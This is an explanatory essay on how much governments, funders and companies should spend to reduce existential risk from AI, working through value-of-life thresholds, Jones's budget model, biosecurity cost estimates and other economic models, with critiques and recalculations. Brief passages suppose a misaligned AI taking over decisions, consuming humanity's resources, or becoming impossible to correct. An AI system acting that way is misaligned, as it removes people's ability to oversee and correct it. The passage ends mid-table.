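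*Resource allocation in public sector programmes*, a comparison of how government departments value life and health, found that the UK health department appeared to have adopted the £15,000 figure for projects other than health technology assessment. It found no other explicit threshold based on evidence about opportunity cost. For countries without their own estimate, *The Use of Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds for Evaluating Health Interventions* reports that two international studies arrived at an average of about half of output per person. That would be around $43,000 per DALY in the United States, and $4,300 in a country with a tenth of its income.

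NICE's range is harder to classify, because ministers chose it. NICE expects the increase to let it approve three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year. Edwards (2026) objects in *Raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong decision* that the money has better uses. She cites University of York research suggesting that £3 billion spent on preventing illness could produce 618,000 QALYs, about three times as many as spending it on treatment. That works out at about £4,900 per QALY for prevention and £14,600 for treatment. The treatment figure is very close to the health department's.

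The third kind of threshold is the cost per life-year of the cheapest way to reduce the same sort of risk. A programme can pass both other tests and still be a poor choice if another removes the same basis point of risk for a tenth of the price. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) cites an estimate of $2.50 per life-year for a $1 billion asteroid-deflection system, counting future generations. A funder who believed that figure and cared only about saving life-years would want a good reason to pay $30 per life-year for anything else. This threshold rises as funders use up the cheapest options.

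The table shows the break-even p for the $1 billion programme under several thresholds, at 40 life-years per death and an assumed $1.33 to the pound:

| Threshold | Per life-year | Break-even p, 82 million deaths | Break-even p, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation VSL, $14.2 million | $355,000 | 0.09% | 0.0009% |
| VSL of $10 million | $250,000 | 0.12% | 0.0012% |
| NICE, £25,000 to £35,000 | $33,000 to $47,000 | 0.65% to 0.92% | 0.0065% to 0.0092% |
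| UK health department, £15,000 | $20,000 | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| US asteroid defence, $0.75 million per life | $19,000 | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| Prevention of illness in the UK, £4,900 | $6,500 | 4.7% | 0.047% |
| Global health charities, $5,000 per life | $125 | Fails at any p | 2.4% |

The right row depends mostly on where the $1 billion comes from. If a government raises it through taxes and people would otherwise have spent it on themselves, willingness to pay is a reasonable threshold. If it comes from a health budget, the threshold should be the opportunity cost in that budget. A foundation that would otherwise buy malaria nets should use the last row.

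### Ten million dollars or five thousand

An online argument in October 2025 depended on this choice. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) summarised Jones's paper for readers interested in effective altruism. Impatient_Longtermist gave worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 as just over $100 million, and interpreted Jones's paper as implying that the United States alone should spend thousands of times more.

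A commenter replied that this was inconsistent, because Jones values a life at $10 million, while charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell save one for about $5,000. The same money would save around 2,000 times as many lives in global health, and with near certainty. The commenter still thought there were good arguments for AI safety, such as the value of future generations and the limit on how much more money proven health programmes can use.

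Impatient_Longtermist agreed with most of this but replied that Jones was trying to make a case policymakers would recognise, so he used the benchmark that US agencies already use and counted only American lives over the next 20 years.

Both sides seem to be right, because they are answering different questions. The $10 million is the most that people would pay to avoid one expected death among themselves, and the $5,000 is the lowest price at which a death can be prevented anywhere. A car buyer who pays $1,000 for an airbag makes no arithmetical error, even though the money could have bought malaria nets. But the $10 million figure is irrelevant to a donor who wants to save as many lives as possible. At p = 1%, the donor's $1 billion would avert 820 expected deaths through the AI programme, or 200,000 through the charities if they could spend it all at $5,000 per life.

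If the VSL is justified because Americans are buying safety for themselves, only American deaths belong in the calculation. About 3.4 million of the 82 million dead would be American, so the break-even p at $10 million per life rises from 0.12% to 2.9%. The lower figure comes from valuing everyone in the world at the American rate. A government that does this has to explain why it doesn't also save foreign lives for $5,000 each.

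### Shulman and Thornley's case for government spending

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use the stricter version, counting only American deaths. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's probability estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

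They propose a package of measures against all three threats, including research on AI safety and governance, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and arms control. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
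2. Across 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected deaths averted.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest VSL that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted for ten years at 7%, it is worth $646 billion.

The benefits are 1.6 times the $400 billion cost. About 79% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefits, $510 billion, exceeds the cost on its own. Shulman and Thornley consider it more reasonable to assume a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of a statistical life of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%. Under those assumptions, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

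The weak point is the assumed 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. To make it plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This explains what the number means but gives no independent reason to believe it. The break-even reduction is more informative: on their cautious assumptions, the package is worth funding if it lowers the risk by at least 0.062 percentage points, about 3% of the starting risk. But this figure covers the whole package, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit would come from the work on AI.

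Ord objected that a package can pass on average even if some of the spending in it isn't worthwhile. Suppose the first $200 billion brings benefits of $560 billion and the second $200 billion brings $86 billion. The whole package passes, with benefits of $646 billion for $400 billion. But the second half loses $114 billion, so a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would stop after the first. Ord expected the justified package to be notably smaller in the United States, and much smaller in the United Kingdom, which has a fifth of the people and, by his estimate, a VSL about a fifth as high.

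Shulman and Thornley accepted the point about marginal spending but replied that they had chosen nearly every input to make the package look worse. They had rounded the cost up from $319.6 billion, assumed that the government pays everything at the start while the benefits come at the end, and left out smaller catastrophes. They think each measure could plausibly pass by itself with more realistic inputs.

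That may be true, but one of their own examples shows how quickly returns can fall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and monitoring would halve the second. Whichever measure comes first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the other removes only 0.25. An analyst who added their separate effects would conclude that the two measures had eliminated the risk, when a quarter of it remained.

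### The biosecurity template

Millett and Snyder-Beattie did a calculation of this kind for biological threats in 2017, and its layout is a useful model for AI. Their formula is:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost of the programme, N the number of events expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the share of the risk that the programme removes. The running example uses the same formula, with p in place of N.

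For C, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used $250 billion, their estimate of the cost of bringing health systems everywhere up to international standards and keeping them there for a century. The World Bank had estimated that such improvements would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They applied the same 20% to deliberate attacks, but assumed the improvements would reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone designing a pathogen to kill everybody would probably make it able to defeat medical defences.

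| Threat | Events expected in a century | Loss from each | Risk removed | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack | 100 | 1 to 10 lives | 20% | $25 million to $250 million |
| Medium attack | 10 | 100 to 1,000 lives | 20% | $2.5 million to $25 million |
| Large attack | 1 | 10,000 to 100,000 lives | 20% | $250,000 to $2.5 million |
| Extinction, from a survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $0.125 to $5 |
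| Extinction, from risky virus research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Extinction, from the pattern of past attacks and wars | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | 10^16 life-years | 1% | $18 to $50 |

The three estimates of extinction risk use very different methods. The first is a range from an informal survey at a 2008 conference. Its low end, 0.05%, is for a natural pandemic and its high end, 2%, is for an engineered one, so the range doesn't measure uncertainty about a single risk. The second multiplies the yearly chance that research on dangerous viruses causes a pandemic by a one in 10,000 chance that the pandemic leads to extinction, a figure the paper calls somewhat arbitrary. The third assumes that the relation between the size and frequency of past attacks and wars continues up to 5 billion deaths, and that a tenth of events that large end in extinction.

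Even at $1,600 per life-year, preventing extinction is more than 100 times cheaper than preventing the large attacks. The difference is almost entirely due to L, the number of life-years at stake. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that humanity would otherwise continue for 1.6 million years with 10 billion people, which gives 1.6 × 10^16 life-years, rounded to 10^16. In the running example, the 8.2 billion people now alive have about 328 billion life-years left, some 30,000 times fewer. Using that figure for L raises the cost per life-year from between $0.125 and $1,600 to between $3,800 and $48 million, a range that runs from excellent value to hopelessly poor value.

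When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future life-years at 5% a year, the survey estimate becomes $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year. That is still within the $100,000 they give as a typical limit for health spending in rich countries, but the estimate from virus research becomes $330,000 to $16 million. They also calculate that, for someone who cares mainly about the near future, the spending is worthwhile if the chance of an existential biological catastrophe is above 0.01% a year.

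### Do not average the ratios

Averaging the costs per life-year from a simulation gives the wrong answer, as it did with Sempere's costs per basis point. Suppose the funder thinks there is an even chance that p is 0.1% or 10%:

| | p = 0.1% | p = 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALYs averted by $1 billion | 3,280 | 328,000 | 165,640 |
| Cost per DALY | $305,000 | $3,050 | $154,000 |

On average, $1 billion averts 165,640 DALYs, so the expected cost is $6,040 per DALY. The mean of the two costs per DALY is $154,000, about 25 times as much. A funder who compared that mean with a threshold of $50,000 per DALY would reject a programme that they should accept.

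*Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, a forum post on this error, gives the example of a $10,000 programme that is equally likely to save 1, 100 or 199 lives. The programme saves 100 lives on average, which is $100 per life, but the mean of the three costs per life is about $3,400. The error grows quickly with uncertainty. If the effect is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, averaging the costs per life overstates the answer by a factor of e^(σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. That factor is about 7 when the top of the effect's 90% range is 100 times the bottom, and about 80 when it is 1,000 times the bottom.

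The usual remedy is to divide the mean cost by the mean effect. *Estimating CE ratios under second-order uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) showed that this "ratio of means" follows directly from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis. The ratio needs some care when the cost is uncertain as well. In the forum post's example, saving one life costs $10, $1,000 or $1,990 with equal probability, so the ratio of means is $1,000 per life. But a donor who gives a fixed $6,000 to a programme that can repeat its work will save 600, 6 or about 3 lives, an average of 203, at roughly $30 per life. For this reason, the post withdraws an earlier recommendation of the ratio of means and instead recommends the average effect per dollar. A funder who commits to a single large project, whatever it costs, should still use the ratio of means.

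Health economists often show the uncertainty with an acceptability curve, which gives the probability that a programme meets each possible threshold. If the five forecasts of p from earlier (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%) are equally likely to be right, the $1 billion programme has an 80% chance of meeting a threshold of $100,000 per DALY, 60% at $50,000 and 40% at $10,000. At $6,000 the chance is only 20%, because only the highest forecast brings the cost below that. The mean of the five forecasts is 5.3%, which gives an expected cost of about $5,700 per DALY, so the programme meets the $6,000 threshold on expected value even though it will probably miss it in fact. Most programmes against rare catastrophes will have this same pattern, and a funder who insists on a better than even chance of good value will turn them down.

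## How large the total budget should be

A cost-effectiveness threshold is used to judge a single programme, but a government also has to decide how much to spend in total. The best total is the one at which another dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety. Jones uses this condition to model how much a country should spend to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone.

### Trading consumption for survival

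In the model, a typical person has an income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of T years, which is ten in the main case, either the catastrophe happens or the danger is over for good. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the utility, or satisfaction, from consumption during the period, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x. V is the utility of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. The main case places no weight on the welfare of future generations.

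One more dollar of spending costs the utility of one dollar of consumption, written u′(c). It also lowers the risk slightly, and the gain is the fall in risk times the value of surviving. At the best level of spending, the cost and the gain are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

With s for the share of income spent, this condition rearranges to

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries values he considers low: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a life worth 180 times yearly consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). Multiplying them gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the country should spend a little under 1.8% of GDP.

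That is only a first pass, because effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises. The full model therefore needs a curve that links the two. If G is total spending over the period, measured in years of GDP, the curve is

δ = δ0 × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

The risk with no spending is δ0, and φ is the share of it that money can remove. ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, δ0 is 1% and φ and ξ are both one half, so half a percentage point of risk remains however much is spent. Spending one year's GDP cuts the other half point to 0.25 points, and spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.125.

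### What Jones finds

These are the best yearly budgets for the ten-year period, changing one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year of GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
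| A year of GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The baseline budget is far above 1.8% because the curve makes spending much more effective than it was in the first pass. At the solution, 1% more spending lowers the risk by about 0.28% of its value, rather than the 0.01% assumed in the first pass. The budget is largest when effectiveness is moderate, because there is little point in spending money that barely reduces the risk, and when spending is very effective, a smaller sum removes most of the risk.

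Sometimes the best budget is zero. This happens when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, which in the model is approximately when

ξ × T × W < 1

W is what people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove all of the removable risk. Jones reduces the value of life to $7.5 million, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left would have only 30 left when the danger arrived. After discounting, this is about 120 years of consumption, and 0.5% of that gives a W of 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1, so some spending is worthwhile. It would fall below 1 if the removable share or the effectiveness were a fifth as large, or if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

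Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The initial risk was drawn uniformly from 0% to 2%, and the share of that risk that could be removed from 0% to 100%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%.

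The 8.1% is an average of the best budgets for 10 million different worlds. A government must choose one budget before it knows which world it is in, and the budget that does best on average across all the worlds may not be 8.1%.

The figures above come from the March 2025 working paper. The published book chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), has almost the same abstract but places the risk in the "next decade or two" instead of the next decade. Its main claim is still that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered.

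### A decade counted as a year

One way to check these budgets is to calculate the spending per death averted. At baseline, a person who consumes $56,000 a year gives up 15.8% of it for ten years, or about $88,500, to reduce their risk of dying from 1% to 0.67%. That comes to about $27 million per expected death averted, nearly three times the $10 million value of a life used in the model.

The working paper appears to mix two units of time. It values a life at 180 years of consumption but applies the spending share to income over the whole ten-year period. In ten-year units, a life is worth 18 periods of consumption, not 180. The first-pass calculation has the same problem. Spending 1.8% of consumption for ten years costs about $10,000 per person, so increasing that spending by 1% costs about $100. At an effectiveness of 0.01, the extra $100 lowers the risk by one in a million, which is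 worth $10. With 18 in place of 180, the first pass gives 0.18% of GDP.

In his introduction, Jones takes the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1% risk and spreads it over 10 to 20 years, which comes to 5% to 10% of income a year. The model does not spread the cost this way.

Putting it back removes T from the zero-spending condition, and the left side becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or about 0.4 without the approximation. Both are below 1, so the best baseline budget is zero. The best budget also becomes zero in every other row of the table except the last, where it becomes 2.7%. By a rough recalculation, the best budget would be zero in about 85% of the simulated worlds, instead of 33%.

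With the units matched, the model gives an annual budget of 8.3% of GDP for an initial risk of 5%, and 15.8% for a risk of 10%. The median answers in the two AI Impacts surveys were also 5% and 10%, although the survey question was broader. So the model can still support very large spending for someone who puts the risk at 5% or more within a decade. It doesn't show that a 1% risk is enough to justify such spending, at least not with the effectiveness that Jones assumes.

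### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones's second argument for large budgets doesn't depend on the model. During the pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back their economic activity in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

He writes that the analogy has many limitations, that the pandemic was relatively short, and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. An earlier paper he wrote with two colleagues estimated that society would give up as much as 28% of a year's GDP to avoid a pandemic with a death rate of 0.44%.

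The 4% should also be compared with the additional share of people who would have died without the response, rather than the 0.3% who died despite it. A loss of 4% of GDP is about $3,400 per person. If the response prevented as many deaths as occurred, Americans paid about $1.1 million per life saved. If it prevented a tenth as many, they paid $11 million. Without an estimate of the deaths prevented, the comparison can support either a low value of life or a normal one.

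Chevalier argues that what Americans gave up in 2020 may be a poor guide to what they would give up to prevent extinction. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. A country that prevents extinction protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing. She also points out that Jones doesn't specify who would do the spending. When she wrote, in September 2025, Congress and the president had maintained funding for asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

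### Whether the money could buy that much safety

No data exist for estimating ξ, because nobody has spent anything close to a year of GDP on AI safety. Jones tries values from 0 to 0.99. One way to judge his baseline is to convert it to a price per basis point of risk removed, the unit Sempere uses in estimates for the AI safety community.

US GDP is about $29 trillion. If spending one year's GDP halves a risk of 50 basis points, the curve implies that the first basis point costs about $840 billion, more than 600 times the top of Sempere's range. Removing a basis point of extinction risk saves 34,000 American lives in expectation, which are worth $340 billion at $10 million each, so it isn't worth $840 billion.

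Suppose the price is lower, but the rest of the baseline stays the same: 50 basis points are removable, and each further dollar cuts what is left by the same percentage as the one before. The best total is then

total = 50 × price × ln(value / price)

where price is the cost of the first basis point and value is $340 billion.

| Cost of the first basis point | Best total over ten years | Share of US GDP each year |
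|---|---|---|
| $840 billion (Jones's baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| $125 billion | $6.3 trillion | 2.1% |
| $10 billion | $1.8 trillion | 0.6% |
| $1.25 billion (top of Sempere's range) | $350 billion | 0.12% |
| $27 million (Sempere's median) | $13 billion | 0.004% |

The budget doesn't rise much above 2.1% of GDP at any price, because safety is a bad purchase when the price is very high and a small budget is enough when it is low. People who are optimistic about safety research should therefore want a smaller budget than people who are moderately pessimistic. Even the $13 billion in the last row is more than ten times what the world would spend in a decade at its 2024 rate of just over $100 million a year.

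The $350 billion in the fourth row is close to the $400 billion package that Shulman and Thornley proposed for AI, pandemics and nuclear war together. They reached their figure by listing measures and adding up the costs, so the agreement is probably a coincidence. But their figure suggests that it is hard to list enough specific measures to spend much more than a fraction of 1% of GDP.

It's hard to see how the larger budgets could be spent. A budget of 15.8% of US GDP is $4.6 trillion a year, enough to employ 23 million people, or one American in fifteen, at $200,000 each. Even 1% of GDP would employ almost 1.5 million, while Sempere estimated that the whole AI safety community had between 300 and 10,000 people. Some of the money could go on computing power, protective equipment or monitoring for new pathogens, but a sudden increase in spending would probably raise salaries long before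 it produced enough trained researchers.

Jones's curve depends only on the total spent, so ten years of spending squeezed into one would work exactly as well. The curve also can't rise, so it doesn't allow for careless spending that increases the risk. A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post about the paper worried about such spending. The commenter doubted that a government spending $100 billion a year on AI risk would do good, because many people who work on the problem already accuse one another of having increased the risk.

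The curve could also be wrong in the opposite direction. It assumes that the first dollars are the most effective, but some protections do nothing until they are complete. For example, a system for verifying an international agreement might cost $500 billion and remove 20 basis points of risk, while half the system would remove none. At $25 billion per basis point, the full system would be a bargain for the United States, but an analyst who looked only at the effect of the first dollar would conclude that the best budget was zero.

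### How much risk to accept for faster growth

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get even larger numbers than Jones. They imagine a planner who cares only about human welfare and must choose between two futures. In the first, there is no transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever. In the second, transformative AI takes over the important decisions, and either everyone dies at once, with probability p, or consumption grows by 30% a year.

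If W0 is total discounted utility without the AI and WA is the total with a safe one, the planner is indifferent when (1 − p) × WA = W0. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

p = 1 − W0 / WA

In the baseline, with a discount rate of 3%, this is 0.28%. The planner would turn down growth of 30% a year if it came with a one in 300 chance of extinction.

The size of the total budget depends mostly on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Growiec and Prettner use the utility function (C^(1 − θ) − 1)/(1 − θ), where C is consumption as a multiple of subsistence. If θ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, which is 2 at their baseline value of 1.5. Someone near the ceiling would gain almost nothing from becoming a thousand times richer and has far more to lose by dying. If θ is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and enough growth can justify a large risk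 of death.

How near the ceiling people are today depends on how far they are above subsistence. The published results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, as though someone who consumes $47,000 a year could survive on $1. The last column of this table repeats the calculation with current consumption at 50 times subsistence:

| θ | Highest acceptable risk, as published | With consumption at 50 times subsistence |
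|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | Anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

So the 0.28% depends at least as much on the subsistence level as on the danger of AI. With a more believable subsistence level, the planner would accept a risk about thirty times higher. Growiec and Prettner call using this kind of utility function for extinction "uncharted territory", and warn that people's attitude to ups and downs in their own consumption may not match their attitude to human extinction.

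They then suppose that nobody can stop the development of AI, and ask what share of consumption the planner would give up, every year forever, to make it completely safe. They use θ = 1 for this, because at higher values the planner would give up nearly everything. For a one-off risk p at the moment of takeover, their formula simplifies to

share = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g/ρ))

where g is the growth rate and ρ the discount rate. With C at 47,000, growth of 30% and discounting of 3%, the inner bracket is 10.8 + 10 = 20.8. A 10% risk is then worth 87.5% of consumption.

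The share is this large partly because the subsistence level is very low, which accounts for about half of the 20.8 in the formula. The rest comes from growth of 30% a year that never stops, which makes the lost future enormously rich. At 5% growth, this part would shrink from 10 to 1.7.

Growiec and Prettner argue that even someone with a very low estimate of the risk should pay at least 10% of consumption a year. They assume a 1% chance of extinction when AI takes over and another 1% chance fifty years later. Under these assumptions, the planner would pay between 12% and 98%, depending on growth and discounting, and 25% if growth is 30% and the discount rate is 3%. They link these inputs to Yann LeCun, although he puts the overall risk below 0.01%.

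But the two 1% figures apply only if AI has already taken over, which has a 0.5% chance of happening in the scenario they construct for LeCun. Someone with those beliefs who had to start paying today would give up about 0.14% of consumption rather than 25%.

All these shares are also what a planner would pay to remove the whole risk with certainty, which no available programme would do. A planner who would pay 25% for complete safety would pay about 3% for a programme that removed a tenth of the risk, and less if the programme might not work. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. They may well be right, since actual spending is close to zero on this scale, but their percentages don't show how much more the world should spend.

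Growiec and Prettner expect a misaligned AI to be deadly because, in pursuing its own goals, it would use up the energy and materials that people need to live. Jones assigns the harm a probability without modelling how it would come about. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises his paper and similar work for assuming the harm without asking what incentives such an AI would have to help or harm people. If the AI often had reason to leave people alone, the initial risk in both models would be lower.

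### What a company would spend

An AI company setting its own safety budget has a simpler problem because it compares the cost only with its own losses. Under Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's well-known rule in information security economics, a company should never spend more on security than about 37% of the loss it expects from a breach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) applies this rule to controls on what AI agents may do.

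If a company has a 1% chance of losing $10 billion, its expected loss is $100 million. Under the Gordon-Loeb rule, it should spend at most $37 million on prevention, and the best amount may be much lower or even zero.

The 37% is 1/e, where e is about 2.718, and it comes from the same kind of curve that Jones uses. If every dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage, the best budget is small when protection is very cheap, zero when it is very expensive, and largest in between, where it equals the expected loss divided by e. The highest budget in the price table above, $6.3 trillion, is also 37% of the value of removing all 50 basis points, which is $17 trillion. Jones's baseline budget was about 177% of the corresponding value, which is another sign that the units don't match.

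The rule holds if the company cares only about expected losses and each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by no greater a percentage than the dollar before. Many security measures break the second condition. Suppose the expected loss is $100 million. If a $60 million system would stop the attack and nothing cheaper would help, the company should spend 60% of its expected loss. If the risk fell in a straight line and reached zero at $90 million, the company should spend the full $90 million, which would leave it $10 million better off than spending nothing. A company that would go bankrupt after a breach may also reasonably spend more than the rule allows, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

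For a catastrophe, though, the more important limit is the size of the company, because a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, however many people die. At a 1% risk, its expected loss is $10 billion, and the rule would cap its budget at $3.7 billion. The expected loss to Americans, at $10 million per life, would be $34 trillion, so the company could follow the rule perfectly and still ignore more than 99.9% of the harm.

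Competition between companies can push safety spending up or down. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing businesses that use it, such as travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each business over the fee. Next, the businesses decide whether to add their own safety training, and then they compete for customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the travel agency pays for the harm, not the provider.

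In this model, agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes customers from its rivals, but the profit it takes from them doesn't add to the industry's total. The provider may spend too little, because it gets only part of the benefit back through its fees. Suppose extra training costs $12 million and would save five agencies $4 million each, or $20 million in total. If bargaining gives the provider only half of that, it would lose $2 million, so it won't do the training.

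A legal minimum standard raises safety spending in the model, but a strict one also cuts profits and could slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy analyzes only ordinary errors and leaves out catastrophic risks. The provider's incentive would be weaker still for those risks. The travel agencies pay for their chatbot's mistakes and pass part of that cost to the provider when they bargain over the fee, but most victims of a catastrophe would have no contract with the provider, and so no fee to bargain over. Jones ends his paper by asking whether governments should tax the chips that AI companies use and spend the revenue on safety research, which would make the companies pay for some of the risk they impose on everyone else.

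## How the time horizon changes optimal spending

For the main budget, Jones assumes that the danger from AI lasts ten years and that people pay to reduce it throughout. A funder might expect the danger to last longer, or might save the money and spend it later. The analyst must also decide how far into the future to count losses. People call all of these "the time horizon", but they are separate choices and each changes the result differently.

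### Three lengths of time

In the $1 billion example, the catastrophe could happen during a ten-year risk window. The analysis counts losses over an evaluation horizon of about fifty years, because someone killed in the tenth year would on average have lived another forty. The spending period is when the funder pays, which in this example is all at the start.

A funder's spending period may differ from the period of danger. For example, a foundation that pays out its money over twenty years will waste most of it if the danger ends after five.

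The example assumes that the programme lowers the risk throughout the ten years, but a safety technique may stop being useful when developers change how they build AI. If the hazard is the same every year and the technique is obsolete after three years, the programme removes only about 30% as much risk. At p = 1%, its cost then rises from $30,500 to about $102,000 per DALY. If the same yearly hazard lasted twenty years and the programme worked throughout, it would act on a risk of about 2%, and the cost would fall to about $15,300 per DALY.

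### Discounting the lost years

The figure of $30,500 is undiscounted, so a year of life lost in 2070 counts as much as one lost tomorrow. At a discount rate of 3%, the 40 years that each victim loses count as about 23. The 820 expected deaths averted then come to about 19,000 discounted DALYs, which cost about $53,000 each. This assumes the deaths would happen immediately. If they would all happen in year ten, another ten years of discounting multiplies the cost by 1.03^10 = 1.34, to about $71,000 per DALY. If the catastrophe is equally likely in each of the ten years, the cost is about $62,000.

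| Discount rate | Cost per DALY, deaths at once | Cost per DALY, deaths in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $30,500 | $30,500 |
| 1.5% | $41,000 | $47,000 |
| 3% | $53,000 | $71,000 |
| 5% | $71,000 | $116,000 |

An analyst who counts only people alive today should also adjust for their aging, since in ten years the survivors will have perhaps 30 years left to live instead of 40. At a 3% discount rate, this raises the year-ten cost from $71,000 to about $84,000.

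The effect of discounting on the decision depends on where the threshold comes from. If the threshold is a VSL divided by the years a victim loses, discounting those years raises the cost per DALY and the threshold by the same factor. Only the delay before the deaths then matters, and at $10 million per life it raises the break-even p from 0.12% to 0.16%. NICE's range, however, applies to QALYs that the analyst has already discounted, usually at 3.5%. At that rate and p = 1%, the programme costs about $57,000 per DALY, which is above NICE's range, whereas the undiscounted cost appeared to be below it. The break-even p rises from 0.65–0.92% to 1.2–1.7%.

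Discounting has a larger effect when the harm is further away. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. They also consider an AI that is almost certainly harmless at first but would cause extinction after fifty years if people were unable to correct it. The planner accepts up to a 1.2% chance of this. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 3% discount rate, at which a loss fifty years away counts for a little over a fifth as much as the same loss today.

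### If the danger lasts longer

Jones also solves his model for risk windows of five and twenty years. The best annual budget is 16.9% of GDP for a five-year window, 15.8% for ten years and 10.2% for twenty. From the five-year to the twenty-year window, total spending rises from 0.85 to 2.0 years of GDP, and the remaining risk falls from 0.78% to 0.62%.

Jones keeps the total risk at 1% whatever the window, so each year in his twenty-year case is only a quarter as dangerous as in his five-year case. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a longer danger calls for a smaller yearly budget. The longer window gives people more time to pay for protection against the same total risk. One reason against spending more is that someone who is 40 today would have only about 20 years left to lose at the end of the longest window.

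That assumption fits a single dangerous event, such as the first time a developer builds an AI system that could take control. If the event comes later, there is more time to prepare, and the wait adds no danger. The assumption doesn't fit the risk of terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, because every additional year gives them another chance.

Jones doesn't report what happens if each year adds risk, but his equation can answer that question too. With s for the share of income spent each year, the best budget solves

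e^(a × s) = a × R × v × (1 − s)^2

where R is the removable risk, which is half the total, and a is 0.693 times the length of the window in years, because one year's GDP halves the removable risk. The value of the remaining life, v, is about 150 years of consumption for the five-year window, 122 for ten years and 74 for twenty, after discounting at about 1% a year. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year, which makes the total risk about 0.5%, 1% and 2%. For the five-year window, a × R × v is 3.47 × 0.0025 × 150 = 1.3, and both sides of the equation are about 1.18 when s is 4.7%. The last two columns of this table are a recalculation of this kind and not Jones's own results:

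| Risk window | GDP per year, total risk 1% (Jones) | Total, in years of GDP | GDP per year, hazard 0.1% a year (recalculated) | Total, in years of GDP |
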